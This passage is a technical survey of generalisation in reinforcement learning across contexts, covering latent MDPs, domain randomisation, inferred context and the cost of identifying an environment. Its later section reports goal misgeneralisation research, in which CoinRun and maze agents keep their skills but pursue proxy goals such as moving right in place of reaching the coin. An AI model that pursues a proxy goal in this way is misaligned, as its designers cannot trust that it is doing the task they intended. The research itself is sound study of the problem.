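A description of the environment helps an agent in new environments only if the agent has learned how to act on it. An agent that trains in a single environment sees the same value of $c$ at every step, so it cannot learn how gravity or mass affects the best action.

Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, supply the missing meaning from knowledge of the physics. Suppose the agent trains in context $c_0$, and let $f^c(s,a)$ be the next state in context $c$. If one knows how quickly the next state changes with the context, one can estimate it for nearby contexts with a straight-line approximation:

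$$f^{c}(s,a) \approx f^{c_0}(s,a) + \partial_c f^{c_0}(s,a)\,(c-c_0)$$

They approximate the reward the same way, including the effect of the changed next state. Each recorded step then yields artificial steps from nearby contexts, and an ordinary learning algorithm can train on them. They call this context sample enhancement.

The motor and weight example shows when this works. Over a time step $\Delta t$, the velocity changes by $(u/m - g)\Delta t$. This is linear in $g$, so data from the Earth give exact predictions for the Moon, but it is not linear in $m$. With a force of 9.8 newtons and training data from a mass of 1 kg, the method estimates $u/m$ for a mass of 1.1 kg as 8.82, and the true value is 8.91. For 1.2 kg it estimates 7.84 instead of 8.17. Doubling the distance from the training context roughly quadruples the error here, from 0.09 to 0.33. For a mass of 2 kg the estimate is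 0, and the true value is 4.9.

Chapman and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for Q-values. If the dynamics, rewards and policy are smooth enough and the discount factor is small enough, the error in a fixed policy's approximate Q-values is at most proportional to $\|c-c_0\|^2$. If the approximate Q-values are within δ of the true ones for every policy being considered, a policy within ε of optimal in the approximate problem is within $2\delta+2\varepsilon$ of optimal in the real one.

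The result requires strong assumptions. The agent must see the context, which must stay fixed within each episode and take continuous values. The reward can't be random. At every step, the agent must also receive the rates at which the dynamics and the reward change with the context, which in practice requires the equations or a simulator that can compute these rates. These assumptions exclude contexts that come in separate kinds, such as normal and reversed wiring, and seeds, since neighbouring seeds produce unrelated levels.

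In the experiments, every agent received the context as an input. Chapman and colleagues compared their method with a baseline trained in one context only and with local domain randomisation, which trained on real episodes from nearby contexts. They treat randomisation as an idealised benchmark because it uses data that their method doesn't use. On a pendulum task with varying gravity and target torque, their method and randomisation both consistently beat the baseline, and their method did much better than randomisation for some large torques. With a simulated cheetah that had to run at a given speed, both beat the baseline at most speeds, but the baseline did best at speeds above 2.6. With a simulated ant that had to run in a given direction, their method roughly matched randomisation, except over one range of directions where it did worse.

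The baseline's inputs were enough for one policy to be optimal in every context, yet the baseline usually did worse than agents that also received some information about neighbouring contexts.

### Goals and instructions as context

Robots increasingly receive their context in words. Zhang, Huang and Du model a robot's tasks as a contextual MDP with fixed dynamics and a reward that depends on the instruction. If the instruction is unambiguous and the cameras show everything relevant, there is a single policy that is optimal for every task.

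Learning it by imitation can take many demonstrations if tasks are only labels. An expert's action in one task may give no information about the right action in another, so $K$ demonstrations spread evenly over 100 tasks leave only $K/100$ for each. Zhang, Huang and Du prove that, in the worst case, the average shortfall of any imitation learner grows in proportion to the number of tasks, up to a limit. A learner that models the dynamics avoids this problem because every observed movement is informative about all tasks, but it needs a way to evaluate the reward in tasks it has never seen.

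In their experiments, two leading instruction-following robot policies succeeded in 1.7% and 0% of trials when objects were in new places, and in 9.6% and 2.4% when a task combined two familiar ones. They often reached for where the object had been in training, or stopped after the first half of a combined task. The World Action Planner, which uses a vision-language model to propose actions and a world model to predict their results, succeeded in 82% and 72% of trials on the two tests. A version that planned without predicting results succeeded in 37.7% and 42%. The planner has other advantages, including a powerful general-purpose model and hand-designed planning stages, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance is lost by representing behaviour as a policy. But missing context can't explain the policies' low scores, since the instruction and the new positions were both visible.

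Instructions may also add very little information to the data from which a policy learns. *LangForce* (2026) compares a robot policy that receives camera images and instructions with one that receives only images. Across 24 simulated household tasks, the policy with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the one without them 44.6%. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the task could usually be inferred from the scene. On a benchmark like this, the principle nearly holds without the instruction, and a high score is poor evidence that a robot follows instructions.

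*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports tests in which the scene stays the same and only the instruction changes. When asked to fetch a different visible object, all the policies tested mostly approached and picked up the object originally paired with the scene. The instruction is valuable here because it alone determines the right action, but the policies had learned to act largely without it. Changing the instruction did affect both their internal predictions and their success rates, so they were not ignoring it entirely.

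Language adds a further complication because, unlike a gravity reading, an instruction can be worded in many ways and still describe the same environment. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) examines whether robot models respond differently depending on whether a spatial instruction mentions the reference object before or after the object to be moved. A jointly optimal policy has to do equally well with either wording.

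Biedenkapp wants researchers to also include abstract contexts, such as an agent's role in a team, the resources available and the law. A self-driving car that leaves Germany may have to obey a general speed limit that doesn't exist on the Autobahn. In terms of the principle, this is a hidden change of reward unless the car knows the rules. He also distinguishes contexts that the environment imposes from those that arise from the agent's own behaviour, such as its battery level, and argues that agents should handle the two differently instead of treating context as one more input.

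The distinction also matters for the principle. The charge of a battery that drains during an episode is part of the ordinary state and doesn't identify an environment, so an agent that can't read the charge has a partially observed problem even if there is only one environment. Similarly, when a car crosses a border mid-journey, the country it is in at any moment is part of the state, while the rules of each country can be the context, fixed for the whole trip. The agent driving the car needs to know both.

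## Can the agent work out the environment from its own experience?

A robot without a friction sensor can still detect how far its feet slide on an unfamiliar floor. An agent with memory can often gather evidence about its context in this way. Whether this restores the principle of unchanged optimality depends on when the agent gets the evidence and how much reward it has lost by then.

### Ways to use the past

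In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song describe several ways to give a policy access to earlier parts of the episode. The simplest is to stack frames, so the policy sees the last few observations instead of only the current one. Agents that play Atari games usually receive the last four screens, which is enough for some games. But the agent controlling the motor that has to hold up a weight can work out gravity only if its stack includes past actions too. A short stack also drops older observations, so if a sign at the start of a maze shows where the goal is, an agent that sees only the last four frames no longer has this information when it reaches a distant junction.

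A recurrent policy is a neural network that updates an internal state at every step, so it can in principle retain information from the whole episode rather than only a fixed window. Peng and colleagues (2018) trained such a policy in simulation while randomising the dynamics. According to Irpan and Song, the policy learned to encode the context in its internal state and so to identify the dynamics implicitly.

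The remaining option is to estimate the context explicitly, which engineers call system identification. Wenhao Yu and colleagues (2017) first trained a "universal" policy that received the true context from the simulator. They then trained a second model to estimate the context from recent states and actions, and at test time the policy received this estimate instead.

The ideal estimator follows Bayes' rule. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study families with finitely many environments and a hidden context. If the agent knows what each environment is like, it can keep a belief $b_t(c)$, the probability of context $c$ given everything so far, and update it after every step:

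$$b_{t+1}(c) = \frac{b_t(c)\, P^c(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{\sum_{c'} b_t(c')\, P^{c'}(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

After each step, the agent updates its belief about the context, giving more probability to contexts that made that step likely and less to the others. The belief, the current state and the number of steps left together contain everything in the history that matters for later decisions.

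An agent that relies on an explicit estimate of the context may never gather the evidence that the estimate requires. Suppose an agent can press a red or a blue button at each step, only one button earns reward, and the agent learns its score only at the end. It can also spend one step on a test that shows which button is correct. A policy trained with the true context never learns to use the test, because it is already given the answer. When an estimate replaces the true context, the policy still doesn't test, so the estimator receives no evidence and the agent has to guess throughout. A recurrent policy trained to maximise return without the context can learn to spend one step on the test and then press the correct button.

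### Why gradient-based adaptation changes the objective

The best-known gradient-based version of meta-learning looks for policy parameters $w$ that work well after a small update in each environment. Instead of maximising the average return of $\pi_w$ itself, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[R_c(\pi_{w_c})\big], \qquad w_c = w + \alpha \nabla_w R_c(\pi_w)$$

where α is the size of the update. As Irpan and Song point out, this is a different objective. Each environment now gets its own policy $\pi_{w_c}$, and the environments share only a starting point and an update rule.

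Suppose an agent chooses once between left and right. There are two equally likely contexts, and the reward is 1 for going right in the first or left in the second, and 0 otherwise. Let $w$ be the probability of going right minus the probability of going left. The return is then $(1+w)/2$ in the first context and $(1-w)/2$ in the second, so every value of $w$ averages 0.5. The gradients with respect to $w$ are $+1/2$ and $-1/2$. From $w = 0$, a single gradient update with step size α = 2 therefore moves $w$ to 1 in the first context and −1 in the second, which is optimal in each. The new objective, the average return after the update, reaches its maximum of 1 even though the principle fails as badly as before.

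Part of the difference lies in what counts towards the score. The agent needs experience to estimate the gradient, and it earns only 0.5 per attempt while collecting it, but the objective leaves those attempts out. If the score included them, the whole procedure would amount to one history-dependent policy that runs across several episodes, and its early losses would lower its score. Irpan and Song also cite a result by Finn and Levine (2018) that a recurrent network can carry out a similar adaptation internally. So whether the same learning mechanism comes close to satisfying the principle depends on whether the score includes the time spent adapting.

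### What finding out costs

Consider the two buttons again, but without the test. The red button is correct in one context and the blue button in the other, and the two contexts are equally likely. In this section, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. A correct press gives a reward of 1 and a wrong press gives 0, so a specialist that knows the context gets a total reward of $H$.

Suppose the agent sees its reward after each press. It has to guess once, and after that it knows the context, so it earns $H - 0.5$ on average. No policy that starts without the context can do better, because nothing distinguishes the two contexts before the first press. The principle therefore fails, but the agent loses only 0.5 per episode on average, or $0.5/H$ per step. This loss is 5% of the specialist's return in an episode of 10 steps and 0.05% in an episode of 1,000.

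Now suppose the first press is final, and the machine repeats that choice for the rest of the episode. The agent learns just as quickly whether it was right, but it can't use the knowledge. It earns $H/2$ on average, as it would without memory, and the loss per step stays at 0.5 however long the episode lasts.

In a third version, a lamp briefly shows the correct colour before the first press. An agent that remembers the colour earns $H$ in both contexts, so the principle holds exactly for history-dependent policies. It still fails for memoryless ones, which can't use the colour once the lamp has gone out.

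For an episode with 100 presses, the best average returns are:

| Version | Without memory | With memory | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward reveals the context | 50 | 99.5 | 100 |
| The first press is final | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A lamp reveals the context in advance | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Long episodes help less if the return is discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a specialist's return in the first version is at most 10, even in an endless episode. The initial guess still lowers the return by 0.5, so the loss is at least 5% however long the episode lasts.

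Real tasks often combine these versions. If a legged robot sees its foot sink into sand before it puts its full weight down, it has something like the lamp. If it slips but recovers, the slip sets it back but gives it information it can use for the rest of the walk. If it falls and can't get up, it gets the information too late to use it.

### How close can memory come to the specialists?

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot in simulation and then using it in the real world. A common technique is domain randomisation, which varies properties of the simulator, such as friction, from one training episode to the next. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) consider $M$ simulated environments, one of which is identical to the real one, and assume that training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average return over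 all $M$. They prove bounds on how far this policy's return in the real environment falls below that of the optimal policy for that environment.

Their central assumption is that mistakes are reversible. In each environment, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, if it chooses its actions well. Their example is a robot arm, which can return to an earlier position in roughly constant time. They also construct a family that violates this assumption, much like the version with the final press. The agent chooses once among $M$ actions, and only one of them leads to a state that gives reward. The best policy guesses, so it loses about $1 - 1/M$ of the specialist's return.

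With the assumption, the loss depends on how easy the environments are to tell apart. Suppose that for every pair of environments there is at least one state and action where the probabilities of the next state differ by a total of at least δ. With $S$ states, the loss in any of the environments is then at most a constant times

$$\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\, \log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}$$

The bound depends on the episode length $H$ only through logarithms, so the loss per step shrinks almost as fast as $1/H$, much as when the agent guesses a button once. If the environments can be arbitrarily similar, the bound becomes a constant times $D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$. The total loss may then grow roughly as the square root of $H$, but the loss per step still tends to zero.

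The square root comes from environments that are hard to distinguish but still differ a little. If choosing wrongly loses $x$ reward per step, an agent needs on the order of $1/x^2$ noisy observations to notice, and by then it has lost about $1/x$. In an episode of $H$ steps, the worst case is an $x$ of about $1/\sqrt{H}$, where the total loss is about $\sqrt{H}$. The agent notices a larger $x$ sooner, and a smaller $x$ adds up to less over the episode. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{DMH}$ for some families, so using memory more cleverly can't remove this loss in general.

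The proof bounds the trained policy's loss without analysing its behaviour. It constructs another policy that seeks out informative states, eliminates unlikely environments and then acts on what it has learned. Suppose this policy loses at most $C$ in every environment. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in any one environment is at most $MC$. With the two buttons and visible rewards, an agent that guesses its first press at random loses 0.5 in each context, so the bound for the trained policy is 1. An agent that always tries red first reaches this bound, since it has the same average loss but loses 1 whenever blue is correct.

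The factor $M$ matters in large families because the policy with the best average may do badly in a rare environment. One of the paper's examples has $4H + 5$ environments, or 405 for an episode of 100 steps. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 1 in a single environment and between 0 and 0.25 in the other 404. Trying it once loses at least 0.25 in each of those 404, more than 100 in total, and gains at most 50 in the remaining one. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it, and falls 50 short of the best possible return in that one environment.

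If rewards are noiseless, a policy that tries the risky action once and then picks the better of the two actions has a regret of at most 0.5 in every environment. It is almost jointly optimal, yet training to maximise average return selects a different policy. So the guarantee that a jointly optimal policy has the best average return does not extend to policies that are only nearly jointly optimal. Minimising the largest regret would favour the policy that experiments.

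Friction and mass vary continuously, so a simulator can produce infinitely many environments. For such families, Chen, Hu and colleagues require that a reasonable share of training environments be close to the real one and that returns change smoothly between them. Their bound gets worse as that share shrinks.

### Learning over several episodes

Some agents get more than one episode to adapt. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that trains on environments from some distribution and then spends $K$ episodes in a new one. Within an episode its policy depends only on the current state and the time step, so all adaptation happens between episodes. The paper shows that for some families of environments, every such policy with no chance to adapt falls short of the specialists by an average of at least half the maximum return.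 This result doesn't cover an agent that can learn during the episode, like the one that guesses a button once and then earns full reward.

Their method, Policy Collection-Elimination, prepares a small set of policies that between them do well in most training environments, and records the return to expect from each. In the new environment, the agent starts with the policy that promises the highest return. If its average score differs too much from the recorded value, the agent discards that policy and tries the next. Let $N_K$ be the smallest number of environments that together account for all but $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the probability. The total regret is then at most of order

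$$\sqrt{N_K K \log^2 K} + N_K$$

when each episode's total reward is at most 1. Without pre-training, the usual bound grows with the number of states and actions instead of $N_K$. Pre-training therefore helps most when a few environments are much more common than the rest. The regret per episode again tends to zero, and a lower bound shows that no method can improve much on this in general.

The advantage of knowing the distribution of environments can largely disappear over a very long test. Ye and colleagues prove that, for some families of environments, knowing the exact distribution eventually reduces total regret by at most a factor of 16. They attribute this to prior knowledge staying fixed while direct experience of the new environment accumulates. The result applies only in the limit of many episodes, so it is of little use for predicting how much prior knowledge would help a robot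 that has to adapt within ten.

### How long does identification take?

Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, give a simple bound on the time an agent needs. They assume that every action in every state provides evidence. More precisely, for any two of the $M$ environments, the distributions of the next state always differ by at least δ in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If the agent knows the environments and picks the most likely one after $W$ observed transitions, it is wrong with probability at most

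$$M e^{-\delta^2 W/2}$$

The number of transitions the bound requires depends much more on how similar the environments are than on how many there are. Suppose a robot's wheels slip 60% of the time on ice and 40% on concrete, whatever it does, so δ is 0.2. The robot needs 265 transitions to push the bound below 1%. The bound is conservative, since checking whether the wheels slipped more than half the time would take about 130. If the rates were 70% and 30%, the robot would need only 67 transitions. With 100 environments, each at least 0.2 apart from every other, it would need 461.

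The same quantity governs how hard it is to learn a good policy when nobody tells the agent what the environments are like. The paper shows that episodes must last at least on the order of

$$\frac{\log(M/\varepsilon)}{\delta^2}$$

steps for any method to reliably find a policy within ε of the best from a polynomial number of episodes. Episodes only slightly longer than this are enough for the paper's own method. The "best" here is the best policy that starts without the context, not a specialist. In a task where the first press is final, an agent could learn this policy perfectly and still earn half of what a specialist earns.

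The computation is still hard when the agent knows the possible environments in advance. Even if the environments are well separated, a polynomial-time method that always approximated the best return would imply P = NP. The paper's planner uses the full history for the first $W$ steps, then commits to the most likely environment and follows the specialist for it. This limits the history the planner has to consider, but its running time still grows exponentially with $W$.

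### When learning becomes intractable

Without any assumption about separation, learning can take an enormous number of episodes. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues construct families in which finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least on the order of

$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions. The construction resembles a combination lock. Only one sequence of $M$ actions earns a reward, and only in one context, while wrong sequences all earn nothing and provide no clue. With 10 states and 10 actions, the numerator is 3.2 million for 5 contexts and 10 billion for 10.

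This lower bound needn't stop a researcher who trains agents in a simulator, because the researcher can read the context from the simulator. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues show that if the agent is told the true context at the end of each episode, its regret over $K$ episodes grows only as the square root of $K$, without requiring the environments to be separated. They assume access to a planner and measure regret against what that planner can achieve. The agent still has to act without the context during the episode, but afterwards it can assign the experience to the correct environment. The lower bound is more worrying for a website operator who never learns a visitor's preferences, or a doctor who never gets a definite diagnosis.

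In small simulated problems with 7 contexts, 15 states and 3 actions, their algorithm found the optimal policy when it was told the context after each 30-step episode. When it was never told the context and had to infer it, the result depended on its initial model of the environments. It did just as well from a good initial model, but from a poor one it settled on wrong estimates and a worse policy. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues later removed the need for a good initial model when the environments are well separated.

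*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) showed that separation isn't essential if there are only a few contexts. For a fixed number $M$ of contexts, its algorithm needs a number of episodes that is polynomial in the number of states and actions, though the exponent grows with $M$, as the lower bound requires. Earlier general methods could need on the order of $A^H$ episodes, which is about $10^{60}$ for $A = 4$ actions and $H = 100$ steps.

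### Experiments with inferred context

Benad and colleagues tested inference on tasks where the context can reverse the effect of a motor or swap two controls. Their method, DMA*-SH, compresses a window of recent transitions into eight numbers, which serve as the inferred context. A hypernetwork uses these numbers to generate some of the weights in three other networks: the policy, the network that estimates Q-values, and a small model that predicts the next change in state. Only the prediction error trains the context inference and the hypernetwork, while the reward trains the rest of the policy.

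The researchers trained each agent in 20 contexts, then tested it in those 20, in 20 new contexts within the same range, and in 20 outside that range. They did 10 training runs per method. The table shows average scores across all three sets, with separate results for non-overlapping tasks and overlapping tasks, where a single policy can do well without context.

| Method | Information about the context | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
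|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago | Recurrent memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DMA | Inferred and appended to the state | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA-Pearl | Inferred as a smooth distribution | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DMA*-SH | Inferred and fed to a hypernetwork | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Concat | True value appended to the state | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | True value fed to hypernetworks | 0.75 | 0.77 |

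On the non-overlapping tasks, every method that used history did far better than domain randomisation without memory. Amago, a general-purpose recurrent agent, came within 0.01 of an agent that had the true context appended to its state. This is what the theory suggests if an agent can recover from a few wrong movements before it notices that its controls are reversed. An explicit estimate was not enough by itself to beat recurrent memory, since plain DMA scored slightly lower than Amago. (Amago also has many more parameters than the other agents, which complicates the comparison.)

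More surprisingly, DMA*-SH outscored both methods that received the true context. An inferred context can't contain more information about the environment than the true one, so the advantage must come from how the agents learned. One clue is that DMA*-SH's representation contained less information about the true context than those of simpler versions of the method, yet led to higher returns. In a task where both mass and the direction of the controls varied, it kept normal and reversed controls clearly apart but blurred the differences between masses. Benad and colleagues argue that discarding unimportant detail makes learning more stable. Discarding such detail also fits the principle, because an agent only needs to distinguish contexts that call for different actions.

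Inferring the context didn't help everywhere. On Walker, with varying gravity and motor strength, domain randomisation was enough, and Benad and colleagues suggest that context can sometimes hinder the agent. DMA-Pearl's smooth representation worked well on overlapping tasks but less well when contexts required opposite actions. The window in DMA*-SH contains states and actions but no rewards, so the method can't directly detect a hidden change of goal. In the two-button task, where only the reward reveals the context, it would be unable to infer it.

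*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested inferred context on a real robot arm, using policies trained in simulation to push a box to a chosen place. It compared three ways to train the estimator, the network that infers the context. The first trains it to predict the true physical parameters, as in Yu and colleagues (2017), whose method nobody had tested on a real robot. The second trains it to produce a description that helps another network predict the next state. The third trains it on the policy's training objective, so that it represents whatever helps the policy earn reward.

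Predicting the next state provides plenty of feedback, but some of what the agent learns may not matter for control. Irpan and Song raise a similar concern about video prediction models, which can learn unnecessary detail about textures and backgrounds. Learning from the policy's objective targets what matters for control, but the feedback depends on a policy that is still changing.

The policies with inferred context did better than the domain-randomised policy without it on both the box-pushing task and a standard simulated control task, given the same amount of training experience. No one way of training the estimator was best on both tasks. The domain-randomised policy received only the current state as input, so the experiment shows that history was useful but not that an explicit estimator is better than a recurrent policy.

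During training, the estimator can also draw on stored transitions from any earlier episode with the same context, so it can have good evidence from the first step, whereas at test time in the real world it has only the current episode. A policy trained this way gets little practice at acting while the context is still uncertain, and little reason to learn movements that would reveal the context. Iannotta and colleagues use a single best estimate of the context, but they point to other work that gives the policy a distribution over possible contexts, so it can act more cautiously while the evidence is weak.

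## If a single optimal policy exists, will training find it?

Even when a jointly optimal policy exists, the best policy in training need not be the best in test, as Irpan and Song caution in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. Let $\Pi^*_{\text{train}}$ be the set of policies that are optimal in every training environment, and $\Pi^*_{\text{all}}$ the set of policies that are optimal in every training and test environment. Then

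$$\Pi^*_{\text{all}} \subseteq \Pi^*_{\text{train}}$$

The principle guarantees only that at least one policy is optimal in both the training and test environments. All policies that are optimal in training earn the same training return, so the training reward does not favour those that are also optimal in the test environments. Which policy the agent learns then depends on the learning algorithm, the network and the order of the agent's experience.

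Training may also never reach the larger set, because even a simple jointly optimal policy can take an astronomical amount of experience to find.

### Running past the coin

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to be learnable. With enough levels and training time, their agents came close to the best possible policy on all its levels. But the coin was always at the far right, so success on those levels doesn't show whether an agent was looking for the coin or the end of the level.

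In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, next to the end wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible location. Only the coin earns reward, so going to the coin is optimal in both sets of levels (ignoring information missing from a single screenshot, such as the player's velocity). In the test levels, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

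Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but acts as if it had a different goal. They distinguish it from capability failures such as dying or getting stuck. The moved coin is still a standard illustration of the problem and appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the size of the effect is easy to misread. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent would miss the coin if it ignored it completely. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that, so they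 may have learned a little about it.

To help identify what the agents had learned, Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. This suggests that the policy was "move right" rather than "go to the wall". The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same training levels.

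In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake if the designer rewards the line in the test, because a policy that seeks lines is then jointly optimal. If the designer rewards the gem, a policy that seeks yellow objects is jointly optimal. The training mazes are the same in both cases, so no learning algorithm can be right in both without further information or a built-in preference.

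*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general proof of this kind. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment but diverge substantially in some other environment. If we know only that a training process returns a capable agent that is optimal in training, the agent may pursue the wrong goal in that other environment. The proof does not show how often this happens.

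### How many distinguishing levels are enough?

The obvious remedy is to include training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents did much better in the test, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. But in mazes where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in one corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

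If even one training level separates the goals, a policy that ignores the coin is no longer exactly optimal in training. In practice, though, training stops at a policy that is only approximately optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal does badly on the true one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the substitute goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so

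$$J^*_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{train}}(\pi) \leq \alpha$$

where $J^*_{\text{train}}$ is the best training average. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, a method that gets within 0.01 of the best average may therefore return a policy that fails in every one of them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a mouse seeking cheese in computer-generated mazes. When the cheese was usually in a corner, agents trained on random levels learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating them in about 1% of levels was enough to stop agents from learning to go to the dish instead. In a third game, agents need keys to open chests and are rewarded only for opening chests. There, about 10% of levels had to distinguish collecting keys from opening chests. With fewer such levels, the agents tended to collect more keys than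 they could use.

A teacher program that selects levels with high regret can give rare levels more weight in training. The agent sees the whole level here, so irreducible regret doesn't affect the teacher's choices. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned to find the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. The most flexible method, when given exact regrets, succeeded in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

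Exact regrets are seldom available, and when the same method had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own record, it did worse than random levels in the game of keys and chests. High returns rarely happened by chance in levels with few chests, so the regret estimates there were misleading. When there were no distinguishing levels, the teacher could help only if it could create them by editing other levels.

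### Which optimal policy does training pick?

If training leaves the goal ambiguous, it would help to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes with one object each, such as a red cross. Some agents saw one kind of object throughout training, and others switched to a second kind halfway through. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

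Training didn't determine these choices, but they weren't erratic. Brown and Young scored each object based on an agent's choices between some of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so neither result is a safe general rule.

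The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. After the second stage, they still preferred features of the first object, even when the second object didn't have them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second object. Reversing the order of the stages could then change their final preferences considerably. So a policy that is optimal in the last training environments may still carry preferences from earlier ones into new situations.

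Brown and Young also built a simple model of the process, which represents an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. It predicted the agents' choices well, including for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to. The result so far covers only coloured shapes in small mazes, but it suggests that the choice among training-optimal policies has some structure.

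### A shared policy that is hard to find

In CoinRun, it is easy to find a policy that is optimal in training, but too many policies meet that standard. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) study a different obstacle, which is how much experience it takes to find a shared policy at all. Their environments have the same states and actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a total reward of at most 1 per episode.

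Let $V^\pi_c(s)$ be the return that policy π expects from state $s$ in environment $c$, and let $s_0$ be the starting state. Both of their main conditions limit how much rewards and dynamics may differ between environments. Weak Proximity also requires a single deterministic policy π with

$$V^\pi_c(s_0) \geq V^*_c(s_0) - \alpha \quad \text{for every } c$$

Strong Proximity requires the same from every state, not just the first:

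$$V^\pi_c(s) \geq V^*_c(s) - \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and every } s$$

When $\alpha = 0$, Weak Proximity includes the principle of unchanged optimality, and Strong Proximity also rules out conflict states away from the optimal path.

If rewards differ between environments by much less than $1/H$ per step and the dynamics are nearly identical, generalisation is trivial. Each policy earns almost the same return in every environment, so a solution to one can be reused in the others. Malik and colleagues show that the problem can become intractable as soon as rewards differ by about $1/H$. They construct families in which one policy is exactly optimal in every environment, each environment is easy to solve on its own, and the dynamics are deterministic and identical. Yet any algorithm needs exponentially many queries to have an even chance of finding a policy within 1/4 of the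 best average return. The exponent grows with the episode length or the number of features that describe each state and action, whichever is smaller.

The proof, in an appendix to *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, uses a binary tree. The agent starts at the top and goes left or right at every step. Halfway down, the tree has split into $2^{H/2-1}$ subtrees. In each environment, every subtree contains exactly one path with a total reward of 1. This path changes from one environment to the next in every subtree except one hidden subtree, where it is the same in all environments.

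Any single environment is easy to solve because the reward comes in small amounts that begin near the top of each subtree. The agent can enter any subtree, search a manageable number of states until it finds some reward, and follow the rewards down from there. But the path it finds is almost certainly a poor one in other environments. To find the shared path, the agent has to find the hidden subtree. The best return from every subtree is 1 in every environment, so nothing above the subtrees indicates which one is right. There are 524,288 subtrees to check for $H = 40$, and about 560 trillion for $H = 100$.

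Two different training environments are enough in principle to identify the shared path, because no other path earns 1 in both. The algorithm still has to search for that path, even though it can draw new environments without limit and query any state directly. Malik and colleagues prove a similar result for families with identical rewards and slightly different dynamics.

Under Strong Proximity, a simple algorithm works. It builds a sequence of actions one step at a time. At each step it draws $n$ environments, replays the actions chosen so far in each, and tries every possible next action. It scores each action by the immediate reward plus an estimate of the best return from the next state, averaged over the environments, and keeps the action with the highest score.

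This works because, with $\alpha = 0$, one policy achieves the best return from each state in all environments, so

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[V^*_c(s)\big] = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_c\big[V^\pi_c(s)\big]$$

The left side is easy to estimate by solving environments separately, but the algorithm requires the right side. In the tree, the left side is 1 at the top of every subtree, while the right side is 1 for the hidden subtree and close to 0 for the others. An algorithm that used the left side would therefore have no basis for choosing among the subtrees.

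If the estimates of the best return are off by at most β, the final policy's average return is within $\varepsilon + 3\alpha H + 3\beta H$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$, when

$$n = \frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2H|A|}{\delta}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. For ten steps, four actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this means about 74,000 environments at each step. That is a lot for such a small problem, but the number grows polynomially instead of exponentially, and it doesn't matter how much the rewards differ.

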